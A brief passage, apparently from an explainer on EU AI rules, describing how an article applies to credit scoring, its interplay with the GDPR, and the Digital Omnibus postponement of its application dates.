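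The article also does not change what happens if the applicant stays silent, which still depends on the GDPR. The article was due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed that to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws.
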